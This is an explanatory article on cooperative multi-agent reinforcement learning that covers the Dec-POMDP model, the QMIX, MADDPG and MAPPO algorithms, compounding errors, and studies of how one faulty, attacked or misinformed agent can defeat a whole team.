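# Why one agent's failure can defeat a whole team in multi-agent reinforcement learning

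## Teams of agents that learn from a shared reward

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An agent may be a robot, a traffic signal or a unit in a computer game. Each agent receives its own observations and chooses its own actions, but the reward depends on what the whole team achieves. Such teams can learn close coordination that nobody programmed. Because of how the members learned to work together, the whole team can also fail when one of them breaks down, makes a mistake or acts on false information.

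At each step, a single agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent is not told which action is right, so it has to discover by trying which actions bring the most reward over time (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*). It learns a policy, a rule that turns what it has observed into an action. The aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value.

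### The team problem, written out

The standard model of a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a list of ingredients. With one letter changed to avoid a clash, and without the time limit that Amato also includes, the list is

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, γ⟩

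Two robots that must carry a table through a door are enough to give every symbol a meaning.

| Symbol | Meaning | The two robots |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | robot 1 and robot 2 |
| S | the possible states of the world | where the table and both robots are, how far the table tilts, whether each grip holds |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | lift, lower, step, let go |
| a = (a₁, …, aₙ) | the joint action: one action from each agent, all at the same moment | robot 1 lifts while robot 2 lifts |
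| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′ | if both lift, the table almost surely rises level; if one lifts, it probably tips |
| R(s, a) | the team reward, one number for everybody | a point for each step towards the door, a large penalty if the table falls |
| Ωᵢ | what agent i can observe | the load on its own arm and the view from its own end |
| O(a, s′, o) | the probability of the agents' observations o after a has led to s′ | how often a force sensor gives a wrong reading |
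| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much a point now outweighs a point later |

A robot cannot see the whole state, so its policy πᵢ works from its history hᵢ, the record of what it has observed and done so far. The policy of the team is simply the product of the individual ones:

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The joint policy is a product of the agents' individual policies, so each agent chooses its action independently, based on its own history. Any coordination has to come from policies that are already compatible.

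The reward R and the transition T both take the joint action as a single input. Lifting the table is right for robot 1 if robot 2 lifts too, but wrong if robot 2 lets go, even if robot 1 observes the same thing in both cases. So an agent can do its part correctly and still bring about a bad result. The robots also can't tell from the shared reward who was at fault, because both receive the same penalty when the table falls. Working out what each agent contributed is the credit assignment problem, which Yuan and colleagues count among the main difficulties of the field.

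This problem is too large to solve by checking every possible policy. If each robot had only two actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each would have 128 possible deterministic policies, by Amato's formula, and the pair would have 16,384. A fourth step takes the number for the pair past one billion. Practical methods therefore rely on neural networks that learn from sampled episodes. The trained team behaves well in situations it met often, but there is no guarantee about how it will behave in others.

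### Training together, acting alone

Most methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. Each agent acts only on its own history, both during and after training. Only during training, which usually takes place in a simulator, does the learning algorithm have access to all the agents' histories and actions, the team reward and often the true state. Amato describes the scheme as the most common one in the field, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls it the dominant model in current research and applications. It is popular because a simulator can supply complete information, whereas robots in the field may have slow communication links or none, and a central controller would have to choose from a set of joint actions that grows exponentially with the size of the team.

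The scheme also affects what happens when a member fails. As training settles, robot 1 practises with a robot 2 that lifts on time, so it learns a policy that responds well to that partner. The estimates that guide learning also assume that partners will keep behaving as they do now. Amato defines the value of a joint action as the return that follows if the team takes that action and every agent then keeps to its current policy. Once the robots are at work, nothing in the scheme checks whether this assumption still holds. Robot 1 can be said to act on an expectation about robot 2, but its network may contain no explicit model of robot 2, only a way of acting that succeeds when robot 2 does its part.

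Agents get some evidence about each other, but often very little. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of StarCraft II battles as a test, in which an agent observes the health and latest action of any teammate within its sight range. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that an agent cannot tell whether a teammate missing from its observation is dead or just out of range. An agent with a memory might sometimes guess from earlier observations, and it has had some practice because units die in training. It has had much less practice with a teammate that is alive, in view and doing the wrong thing, because ordinary training includes little of that beyond the random moves agents make to explore.

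### Three algorithms and two test environments

Three algorithms appear often in experiments on failing teams. One is QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent has a network that scores its own actions, and a mixing network, used only in training, combines the scores into one value for the team. The mixing weights are never negative, so a higher score for one agent never lowers the team's value, and each agent can take its own best-scoring action. QMIX is the best-known example of value factorisation, which builds the team's value out of one value per agent. Amato notes that QMIX's version should fail where the right action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment, as it does with the table.

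*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG. Each agent has an actor, the network that holds its policy, and a critic, a network that estimates the return. The critic is centralised, meaning that it receives the observations and actions of all agents, while the actor receives only those of its own agent. Only the actors remain after training. Amato writes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, because newer methods often perform better, but that the centralised critic has spread throughout the field.

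MAPPO is the most successful of those newer methods. It extends PPO, a single-agent algorithm that limits how far one update can shift the policy, by adding a value function that uses global information and is needed only during training. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found that it did at least as well as QMIX on most of the StarCraft maps. On one of the hardest, six units against eight, its median win rate was 88 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for QMIX. These figures measure nominal performance, the team's score without any disturbance, so they don't show how either team would cope with a failed member.

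In the StarCraft test, called SMAC, each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's scripted opponent. A unit can see to a distance of nine and shoot to a distance of six. According to *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a harder successor, the units cannot communicate explicitly. The main measure is the win rate, and running out of time counts as a defeat. Some of the 14 scenarios depend on a particular formation. In one, six units must block a narrow corridor so that 24 enemies cannot surround them.

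The scoring affects how large a failure appears. In the version that *Shapley Machine* (2025) describes, the team earns points for damage, plus 10 for each enemy it defeats and 200 for winning the battle, all scaled so that the maximum return is 20. Leaving damage points aside, a team of five that defeats all six enemies earns 260 points before scaling, while one that defeats five and then loses earns 50, about four fifths less. The win rate shows an even larger gap because it counts the second battle simply as a loss.

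The other test environment, the multi-agent particle environments (MPE), is much simpler. Agents move as particles on a flat surface with a few landmarks, and Lowe and colleagues built several small games on it. In cooperative navigation, the agents must spread out so that every landmark has an agent near it, without bumping into each other. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that the released code first penalizes the agents that collided and then spreads the penalty over the whole team.

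Another MPE game, cooperative communication, has only two agents. The listener has to reach one of three landmarks, but only the speaker, which does not move, knows which one. Older methods such as DDPG, the single-agent forerunner of MADDPG, failed at this game, and the listener learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks. With MADDPG, the listener reached the target 84 per cent of the time. However, a broken speaker would do more harm to the MADDPG team, because its listener has learned to go where the speaker sends it, than to a team whose listener ignores the speaker.

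Both environments are dated. Amato groups them with earlier work and describes SMAC as nearly fully observable, which makes it a weak test of what happens when agents cannot see each other. Reporting habits are another reason to treat published numbers with care. Amato cites a 2022 review in which Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers and found that most used a single environment and a third gave no measure of uncertainty.

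### Where such teams work

In the September 2026 version of the text, Amato lists warehouse robots, military drones, traffic signals, autonomous driving and power systems among the applications, but does not say which are in use. Being listed is therefore weak evidence that an application has a learned team running outside a laboratory.

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested the reliability of MADDPG, MAPPO and a relative of MAPPO in what they call real-world environments: traffic signals, voltage control in power networks, groups of quadrotor drones and robot hands. All four run on simulation engines. The traffic and voltage tasks use data from real roads and a real grid, and Li and colleagues describe the drone and hand tasks as close enough to the hardware for a policy to transfer directly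 to physical robots with the same dynamics. These tasks are much more realistic than particles on a plane, but the consequences of an agent's failure are still simulated. Li and colleagues give this gap as a reason for their study, because policies that developers tune in ideal simulators often perform poorly under real-world uncertainties.

### A share of the result, or all of it

One agent's failure can defeat a whole team, even when the other agents still work. If one robot in a team of ten breaks down, the loss can be much greater than the tenth we might expect.

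Some tasks do have slack of this kind. In one of the MPE games, the reward depends on whichever agent is closest to the target, so only one agent has to get there, although the others are useful as decoys against an opponent. A small mathematical example, which Lowe and colleagues use for a different purpose, has no slack. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the team earns a reward only if all the choices match. One agent that chooses differently brings the reward to zero, however many teammates choose correctly, so adding agents makes the team more fragile. If the agents have settled on 1 and each independently slips one time in a hundred, a team of ten succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and a team of fifty only about 60 per cent.

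In many tasks, losing one agent prevents the team from earning only part of the reward. *Exploring Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Agent Malfunction* (Pina and De Silva, 2025) uses a game in which four agents have 100 steps to cut down 12 trees. Each tree needs between one and four agents working at the same time, and the team earns 20 points for each tree it cuts down. If the four kinds of tree are equally common and one agent stops permanently, the team can no longer cut down the three trees that need four agents. It can still earn three quarters of the points if the other agents adjust. If every tree needed four agents, the team would earn nothing after the same breakdown.

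Pina and De Silva made one agent act at random partway through training to simulate faults such as a failing battery or a cyberattack. The team's reward dropped abruptly with every method they tried. It rose again if the agent returned to normal but stayed low if the agent remained faulty, even though training continued and the three healthy agents could in principle have learned to work around the fault. The number of agents a task requires therefore sets only an upper limit on what the remaining agents can achieve, and what they have already learned may keep them well below it.

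## Defining failure: how a wrong decision differs from a misclassified image

The faulty agent in Pina and De Silva's tree-cutting game acted at random, so it probably chose a useful action now and then. Knowing that it was broken therefore doesn't tell us how many of its actions were wrong or how much each one hurt the team, so we need three separate terms. A decision error is an action clearly worse for the team than the one the trained agent would normally take. A failed agent is one that no longer follows its trained policy, or follows it on false input, whatever the cause. A team task failure is an episode in which the team misses its goal or its return falls below a threshold that the testers fixed in advance.

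Any of these can occur without the others. A healthy agent can make a decision error in a situation it rarely met in training. A failed agent can be harmless if the task doesn't need it, and a team can lose a battle even when every member does exactly what it learned to do. Whoever approves the team cares about task failures, but it is much easier to measure how often an agent picks the wrong action. That measure is usually good enough for an image classifier, but it can be badly misleading for a team.

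### Two mistakes, step by step

Suppose a classifier mislabels one in a thousand photographs of road signs. A tester can estimate this rate by running the classifier on photographs whose correct labels are known and counting the mistakes, about ten in ten thousand photographs. A wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph, so the order doesn't matter. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, and the standard theory of supervised learning (learning from examples with correct answers attached) relies on this property.

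Suppose two robots are carrying a table, and robot 1 lowers its end when it should have lifted. The table tilts, and this new state changes what both robots observe at the next step, even though robot 2 has done nothing wrong. Robot 2 may respond badly, and its response changes the state again. The penalty may arrive only twenty steps later, when the table hits the door frame. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that a single learner's policy influences the inputs on which it will later be tested, so the assumption of independent data fails.

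Whether an agent's decision is correct also depends on what its teammates do. A photograph of a stop sign has the same correct label whatever the other photographs show, but lifting the table is right only if the other robot lifts too. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if exactly one of them chooses 1, nothing if both choose 0, and loses 1 if both choose 1. Whenever one agent chooses 0 more than 60 per cent of the time, the other does better on average by choosing 1. But if both switch to 1 at once, the team loses 1, the worst result in the game. It is hard to say which agent made the mistake, because each choice was right given what the other used to do.

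The trained policy can't define the correct action either, because an agent that departs from it will occasionally do better. The remaining option is to measure how much an action changes the return.

### What a wrong action costs

Reinforcement learning has an exact way of doing this. Let π be the policy of the trained team, and let V(s) be the return that the team can expect from state s if everyone follows π. Let Q(s, a) be the value of joint action a in that state, with everyone following π afterwards. The difference is the advantage of the action:

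A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A negative advantage measures how much expected return the team loses by taking that action once. Suppose the robots are 60 steps from the door, earn a point per step and discount by 0.99, which makes the rest of the trip worth about 45 points. If robot 1 lets go, the table falls, the team pays a penalty of 30 and the episode ends, so the advantage is about −75. If robot 1 only pauses for one step and the table stays level, everything happens one step later and the advantage is about −0.45. Counting wrong actions would give one error in each case.

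The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved, adds these prices up. Let π̃ be the policy of the same team with something wrong in it, and J the expected return from the start. Then

J(π̃) − J(π) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γ A(s₁, a₁) + γ² A(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E is an average over episodes, and the states and actions are the ones that occur when the team follows π̃. In words, the loss is the sum of the action disadvantages, discounted by time, over the states that the erring policy visits.

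The proof is short. Keep a running forecast during the episode: the reward collected so far, plus what the trained team could expect from the current state onwards. At the start the forecast is J(π), because nothing has happened yet. At the end it is the return that the team really obtained, which on average is J(π̃). Each step moves the forecast, on average, by the discounted advantage of the action taken, so the total movement is the sum of the advantages. (In a Dec-POMDP, s has to stand for the true state together with all the agents' histories. The argument is otherwise the same.)

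For a team with one failed agent, *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the sum in which one player deviates and all the others keep their policies. *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) splits the sum into one term per agent, and the term is zero for any agent whose policy has not changed. On paper, all of the loss therefore comes from the failed agent.

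That is correct as arithmetic, but it doesn't show that V depends on the teammates. When robot 1 tilts the table, the size of the loss depends on how well robot 2 copes with the tilt. The team loses a few points if robot 2 has learned to steady a tilted table, but the whole trip fails if robot 2 keeps walking. Engineers can therefore reduce the loss from a wrong decision without changing the agent that makes it.

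The choice of states matters just as much. The lemma weights each disadvantage by how often the erring team visits the state where it arises, and a healthy team may almost never visit that state. Kakade and Langford warn of a related mismatch in training, where advantages that are small in the states one policy visits may be large in the states another visits. Testing only the healthy team therefore samples the wrong states.

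### Errors over a whole episode

The lemma is exact, but using it requires the advantage of every action in every state, which nobody has for a realistic task. Ross and Bagnell's result needs only an error rate. Their subject is imitation learning, in which a learner trains on an expert's recorded actions just as a classifier trains on labelled photographs. If the learner departs from the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and a single step can cost at most 1, then over T steps the learner's extra cost is at most

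T² × ε

A classifier that made T separate predictions would make only T × ε mistakes on average. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for the extra factor of T. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the learner is completely lost from then on, it loses that step and all the remaining ones, or T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding over all t gives an expected loss that grows roughly with T²ε until it approaches its maximum, T.

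With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the bound is 10 steps and the sum is about 4.9. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the loss would be 0.1 steps. Doubling the episode to 200 steps raises the sum to about 19, nearly four times as much.

The large number depends on the learner never getting back on course. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a milder bound, u × T × ε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If the wrong action is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again proportional to T². In the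 lemma's terms, u is the largest disadvantage of any single action, so it measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake.

Researchers still dispute how often errors compound this way. Ross and colleagues say that the T² bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it, but it describes the worst case. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) measured the loss of imitating policies on simulated bodies such as a humanoid and a dog, and found that it depended strongly on episode length. The dependence was weaker for DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues in which the expert also supplies the right action for states that the learner has reached by mistake. The same experiments suggest that a deeper cause than chance errors is that the learner may have no policy available that matches the expert's.

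Results from robot manipulation are mixed too. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), six methods that imitate an expert one action at a time succeeded in only 0.5 to 9.8 per cent of trials, averaged over 51 tasks. Robots often do better if they commit to several actions in a row without using new observations, and the usual explanation is that this reduces compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors played a large part in this advantage when the learner had only 100 demonstrations, and a much smaller part when it had more. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) likewise concludes that compounding alone may not account for the advantage. However, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that in some control problems the error can grow exponentially with the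 number of steps, which is far worse than growing with its square. The safest reading is that a low error rate guarantees very little by itself, and that the damage from errors depends on the task.

A team has more chances to go wrong than a single agent. Five agents acting for 100 steps make 500 decisions in an episode. If each decision has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, all 500 are right in about 61 per cent of episodes (0.999⁵⁰⁰). About 39 per cent of episodes contain at least one error, and about 30 per cent contain exactly one. A batch of 500 photographs labelled at the same error rate would contain a mistake just as often, but one wrong label would not make the batch a failure, because the other 499 would still be right.

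How alarming the 39 per cent figure is depends on how much of the episode each error affects. At the same error rate of 0.1 per cent, the team loses an average of half a step out of 100 if each error affects only the step on which it occurs, and more than 21 steps if each error ruins the rest of the episode. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, since an agent that gets into an unfamiliar state tends to make several in a row. For a given average rate, the errors are therefore concentrated in fewer episodes.

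### One disturbed Stalker

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) were the first to show this experimentally in a learned team, in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They knew of no earlier study of cooperative teams under attack. They used QMIX on the SMAC map 2s3z, in which each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots. They attacked one Stalker, while the other four agents kept their learned policies.

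Lin and colleagues first took direct control of the Stalker's actions to see how much harm one member could do. They tested four replacement policies, each over 500 battles. The simplest chose randomly among the available actions. Another took the action that the Stalker's own network scored lowest, and a third took the action that led to the lowest team value according to QMIX's mixing network. The fourth was a worst-case policy, trained with reinforcement learning to lower the team's return as far as possible, treating the four teammates as part of the environment.

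| What the Stalker did | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Followed its trained policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Acted at random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Took the action with the lowest team value in the mixing network | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Took the action its own network scored lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Followed a worst-case policy (two versions) | 9.39 and 9.35 | 0% |

The second row is the most relevant to breakdowns, as opposed to attacks. A Stalker acting at random has no plan, yet its team loses more than 96% of its battles. Optimising the Stalker's actions to harm the team removes the last few wins and lowers the reward by less than two further points, so most of the damage comes from losing a useful fifth member.

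Replays of the battles fit this explanation. When the Stalker took the actions that either network scored lowest, it walked out of the enemy's sight, hid, and was still alive when its team had been beaten. Under the worst-case policies it also left at once and hid, but it moved towards the enemy when its team was almost defeated and usually died too. It sometimes lured teammates along. The Stalker's absence left four agents that had learned to win as a group of five to fight five opponents.

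In the second part of the experiment, Lin and colleagues let the Stalker keep its own network and altered only what it observed. Each observation consists of 96 numbers between −1 and 1. In the most damaging version, the alterations added up to 8.3 on average, or less than 0.09 per number if spread evenly. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4, a loss of 10.62 points, compared with 10.65 under direct control. Its win rate fell to 0 per cent from 98.9 per cent according to the abstract, or from slightly more according to the table. An agent that faithfully follows its policy on false input can therefore do as much harm as one that somebody else controls, so the definition of a failed agent covers both.

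Lin and colleagues warn that a high rate of misclassification is not enough to make a reinforcement learning system fail, because the wrong actions also have to affect the long-term reward. Several of their results support this. One disturbance pushed the Stalker's network away from its preferred action, without regard to what it did instead, and the team still won 28.7 per cent of its battles, compared with 3.4 per cent under random actions. An agent pushed away from its first choice may well take its second, which is often nearly as good. Part of the gap may also come from steps on which the disturbance didn't change the action, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their kind.

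A second comparison shows more clearly that a disturbance's success rate doesn't determine how much reward the team loses. Lin and colleagues recorded how often each disturbance made the Stalker take the intended action. They succeeded slightly less often when they aimed for the actions of a worst-case policy than when they aimed for the actions the Stalker's own network scored lowest, but the team lost more reward with the worst-case policy's actions (10.62 points against 9.78). The size of the disturbance didn't predict the loss well either. One method altered the observations by 20.4 in total, more than twice as much as the most damaging method, but reduced the team's reward by only 8.4 points.

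The damage from an attack depends on both how often it causes errors and how much harm each one does. With the smallest fixed disturbance, the team still won more than 80 per cent of its games when the attack aimed for the worst-case actions, but only 2 per cent when it aimed for the lowest-scored actions. This is probably because a small disturbance often could not shift the Stalker's network from the action it would otherwise choose to the worst-case one.

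The team's own value estimates can't show how much harm a failure would do, because they assume that every agent takes its best action. Lin and colleagues note that the estimates become inaccurate when one agent does not. In the table, the actions with the lowest estimates from the mixing network did marginally less harm than those with the lowest estimates from the Stalker's own network. The worst-case policy, which learned from the outcomes of actual battles, did more harm than either. A developer therefore has to run the team with the failure in it to measure the harm.

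These results come from one map and one algorithm. Altering the observations also required access to the inside of the Stalker's network, which an outsider would not normally have, and an ordinary sensor fault would not alter them in the same way. The random-action result needed no such access, so it applies more readily to breakdowns. Chance is a smaller concern, because the disturbed teams played 100 battles per setting, and no wins in 100 is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would hardly change the conclusion. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later repeated the set-up with a different disturbance, averaged the results over ten random seeds, and again found that team reward and win rate fell sharply. This makes the result more reliable but not more general, since the later test used the same map and algorithm and again a single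 Stalker.

Lin and colleagues also propose that the same cooperation that makes a team effective makes it vulnerable to the failure of one member. Their experiment is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it. A test would need to cause the same failure in a second team that cooperates less but wins about as often. The team might lose an even battle simply because it has lost a fifth of its fighting force, however the other four agents had learned to play.

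### Classifiers that cause cascades

This comparison arguably understates the harm a misclassification can do. Classifiers often work inside larger systems, where a single wrong label can do great damage. If the classifier in a self-driving car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the car brakes, which changes the camera's next pictures and forces the driver behind to react, much as with the tilted table.

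The objection is right, and Ross and colleagues cite a case that makes it precise. Kääriäinen studied a predictor that works through a sequence, using its previous output as part of its next input. In training it sees the correct previous output and is wrong with probability ε. In use, one wrong output leads to another until a second slip happens to cancel the first. With a 0.1 per cent error rate and a sequence of 100, the formula that Ross and colleagues quote gives about 4.7 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if the predictor always received the correct previous output. Its errors compound even though it learned from labelled examples and has no reward, teammates or physical surroundings.

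The imitation learners in Ross and Bagnell's theorem are similar, since they also learn by ordinary supervised learning. If an agent learns by trial and error but makes only one decision per episode, its errors can't compound within the episode. With T equal to 1, the bound T²ε is ε, and the lemma has a single term.

So the two kinds of error differ in whether the system's outputs affect its later inputs, not in how the system learned. Engineers call this feedback a closed loop. A driving system or a team of robots works in a closed loop, while a photograph sorter does not. A cooperative team is harder still because several policies share the loop, so one agent's output becomes part of what the others observe. Five robots trained purely by imitation would be exposed to this problem in the same way as five trained with QMIX.

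Testing on recorded battles therefore misses the consequences of a wrong decision. A developer could feed the recorded observations to a Stalker with a faulty sensor and count how often it chooses the same action as before. It might do so 99 per cent of the time, but the other one per cent of its choices would not change the recording. The enemy would stand where it stood in the original battle, and the Stalker would still be beside its four teammates.

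## Listing the sources of uncertainty: environment, other agents and sensors

To simulate a team with a fault in it, a list of faults must be more precise than "robot 1 might go wrong". The Dec-POMDP is a good starting point for the list, because anything that training held fixed may differ in use. The transition T or the reward R may not match the simulator, a teammate may stop following its policy, or an agent may receive a wrong observation. Li and colleagues organise their tests in much the same way, with six disturbances of observations, six of actions and one of the environment.

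### A different environment

Suppose a team trains in a simulator where the floor is dry and the table always weighs the same. If the real floor is wet and the real table is heavier, the same joint action leads to different states, so the transition function T has changed. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020), Zhang, Sun and colleagues say their interest in this problem came from autonomous car racing.

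They model it as a robust Markov game, an idea from operations research. A Markov game describes several agents that act in one environment, each with its own reward, and a cooperative team is the case in which all the rewards are equal. The robust version replaces the single T and R with an uncertainty set, the range of transitions and rewards that the designer considers possible. It then assumes that the worst member of the set applies in every state. If the teammates keep to their policies, the value V that agent i can count on satisfies

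V(s) = max over πᵢ of the min over R̄ and T̄ of E[ R̄(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

where R̄ and T̄ range over the set and the next state s′ follows from T̄. The designer does not need to know how likely each member of the set is. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the states and actions are finite and the sets are closed and bounded, a robust equilibrium exists. This is a joint policy from which no agent gains by deviating alone, even in the worst case.

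The designer usually builds the set around the nominal model T⁰, the transition in the simulator. The set can be as simple as an interval. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024) uses a game about protecting fisheries in which one parameter may lie up to 0.005 on either side of its nominal value. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, use two more general forms. One is contamination,

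T̃ = (1 − ρ) T⁰ + ρ ν

where ν can be any transition at all, so that anything may happen with probability ρ. The other, based on total variation distance, contains every transition that moves a probability of at most ρ from some outcomes to others.

Even a small ρ can have a large effect over an episode. Suppose the table tips with probability 0.001 at each step in the simulator and the door is 60 steps away, so the robots reach it 94 per cent of the time. With ρ = 0.01, total variation allows a tipping probability of 0.011. If that worst case applies at every step, the robots reach the door only about half the time.

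An error in the reward is harder to notice, because agents don't use the reward once training is over. If electricity prices change after training, a team that controls a building keeps doing what it learned under the old prices and runs up a large bill.

A changed environment is harder for a team than for a single agent because the worst environment for one agent may not be the worst for the team. Suppose drone 1 can take a direct route, worth 6 points in a west wind and 3 in an east wind, or a sheltered route, worth 4 in either. Drone 2 has only one route, worth 6 points in a west wind and 12 in an east wind. If drone 1 prepares for its own worst case, the east wind, it takes the sheltered route. But the team scores at least 15 points in an east wind whichever route drone 1 takes. The team's worst case is the west wind, in which it scores 12 points if drone 1 takes the direct route and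 only 10 if drone 1 takes the sheltered one.

Qu and colleagues prove that this kind of mismatch can break value factorisation, the method behind QMIX. They solve this by computing every agent's values for the same environment, the one worst for the team. If the real environment lies inside the uncertainty set, the team's value there is at least as high as the robust estimate. The proof assumes that the agents' combined observations reveal the full state.

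The experimental gains vary. Qu and colleagues trained teams to control heating and cooling in a simulated building, then changed both the climate and the season. With total variation, the normalised return of QMIX rose from 0.478 to 0.520, but the standard errors were about 0.05, so this could be chance. The gain was clearer for VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' values (0.440 to 0.627), though an existing robust method reached 0.624 with VDN. On a StarCraft map, the improvement in win rate first grew and then shrank as a higher ρ enlarged the uncertainty set, because a team that prepares for too much becomes overcautious.

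Computing robust policies also takes a lot of data because there are so many joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 9.8 million. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) compares the guarantees for several algorithms. One earlier algorithm needs samples in proportion to the product of the agents' action counts, and another needs them in proportion to the sum, which is only 50 in this example.

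However, the second bound grows faster with the episode length (sixth power instead of third) and the required accuracy (fourth power instead of second). For 100 steps and a tolerated error of one point, ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about five times larger than the first bound with ten agents but about a million times smaller with twenty. Gai and Shi extend the saving to very large or infinite state spaces if the nominal environment has a certain linear structure for each agent. Their algorithm finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, which may require the agents to coordinate their random choices. Agents that act separately would need a shared random signal to do this.

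### A teammate that behaves differently

A teammate may crash, run out of battery, receive a software update or give way to a replacement from another supplier. In all these cases T and R stay the same, but the joint policy changes. A convenient way to write this is as a mixture:

π̃ⱼ = (1 − e) πⱼ + e π̂ⱼ

At each step, agent j follows a faulty policy π̂ⱼ with probability e and its own policy πⱼ otherwise. If e = 1 and π̂ⱼ does nothing, the agent has broken down completely. Li and colleagues try three kinds of faulty policy: random actions, actions that look worst at that moment, and a learned worst-case policy.

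The healthy agents experience this as a change in their surroundings. From the point of view of agent i, the probability of reaching s′ after action aᵢ is an average over what the others might do:

Tᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′) = sum over a₋ᵢ of π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | h₋ᵢ) × T(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), s′)

where a₋ᵢ, h₋ᵢ and π₋ᵢ are the actions, histories and policies of everyone except agent i. Suppose robot 2 normally lifts on time in 99 per cent of cases, and the table stays level whenever both robots lift. If robot 2 now follows a policy that never lifts with e = 0.2, lifting works for robot 1 only 79 per cent of the time. Robot 1 may find that its best action has changed, although neither the floor nor the table has.

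This problem, called non-stationarity, begins during training. Yuan and colleagues note that because all the agents learn at once, the environment keeps changing from each agent's point of view, and learning is not guaranteed to settle. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics*, add that estimates of future reward are least reliable early in training. This source of change disappears once the developers freeze the policies, but a later update to one agent brings it back. For example, an update that makes robot 2 lift half a second faster may improve its score in a solo test but cause the table to tip when the robots lift it together.

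It may also be unclear whose policy to list as a source of uncertainty, since a StarCraft unit may die because of its teammates' choices as well as its own. Hazra and colleagues therefore measure safety by the number of agents the whole team loses.

In the mixture formula, each step is faulty or not independently of the others, so with e = 0.2, the chance that the next ten steps are all faulty is about one in ten million. Real breakdowns often last ten steps or many more. A team can pass a test with scattered errors and never have to work with a member missing, so the list needs a separate entry for a fault that begins at some step and persists.

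### A false observation

Sensor error leaves the agent's policy and the environment as they were, but the policy receives the wrong input. If õᵢ is the disturbed observation and h̃ᵢ the history that contains it, agent i draws its action from

πᵢ(aᵢ | h̃ᵢ), with õᵢ no further than d from the correct observation

while the world continues from its true state. The limit d keeps the disturbance realistic. He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, list measurement error, noise, missing information, communication problems and attacks among the causes. In their example, two agents have to cross paths. One of them receives a wrong position for the other, chooses a straight line that looks safe, and they collide. A robust agent would instead keep clear of every position the other might really occupy.

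The Dec-POMDP allows for imperfect sensors through the observation function O. But O is fixed, so it describes noise with the same statistics whatever the team does. It can't describe the worst case, because the most harmful error depends on the team's policy. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a state-adversarial Markov game, in which each agent has an opponent that knows the true state and chooses, within a permitted set, which state the agent observes. If the opponents' policy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

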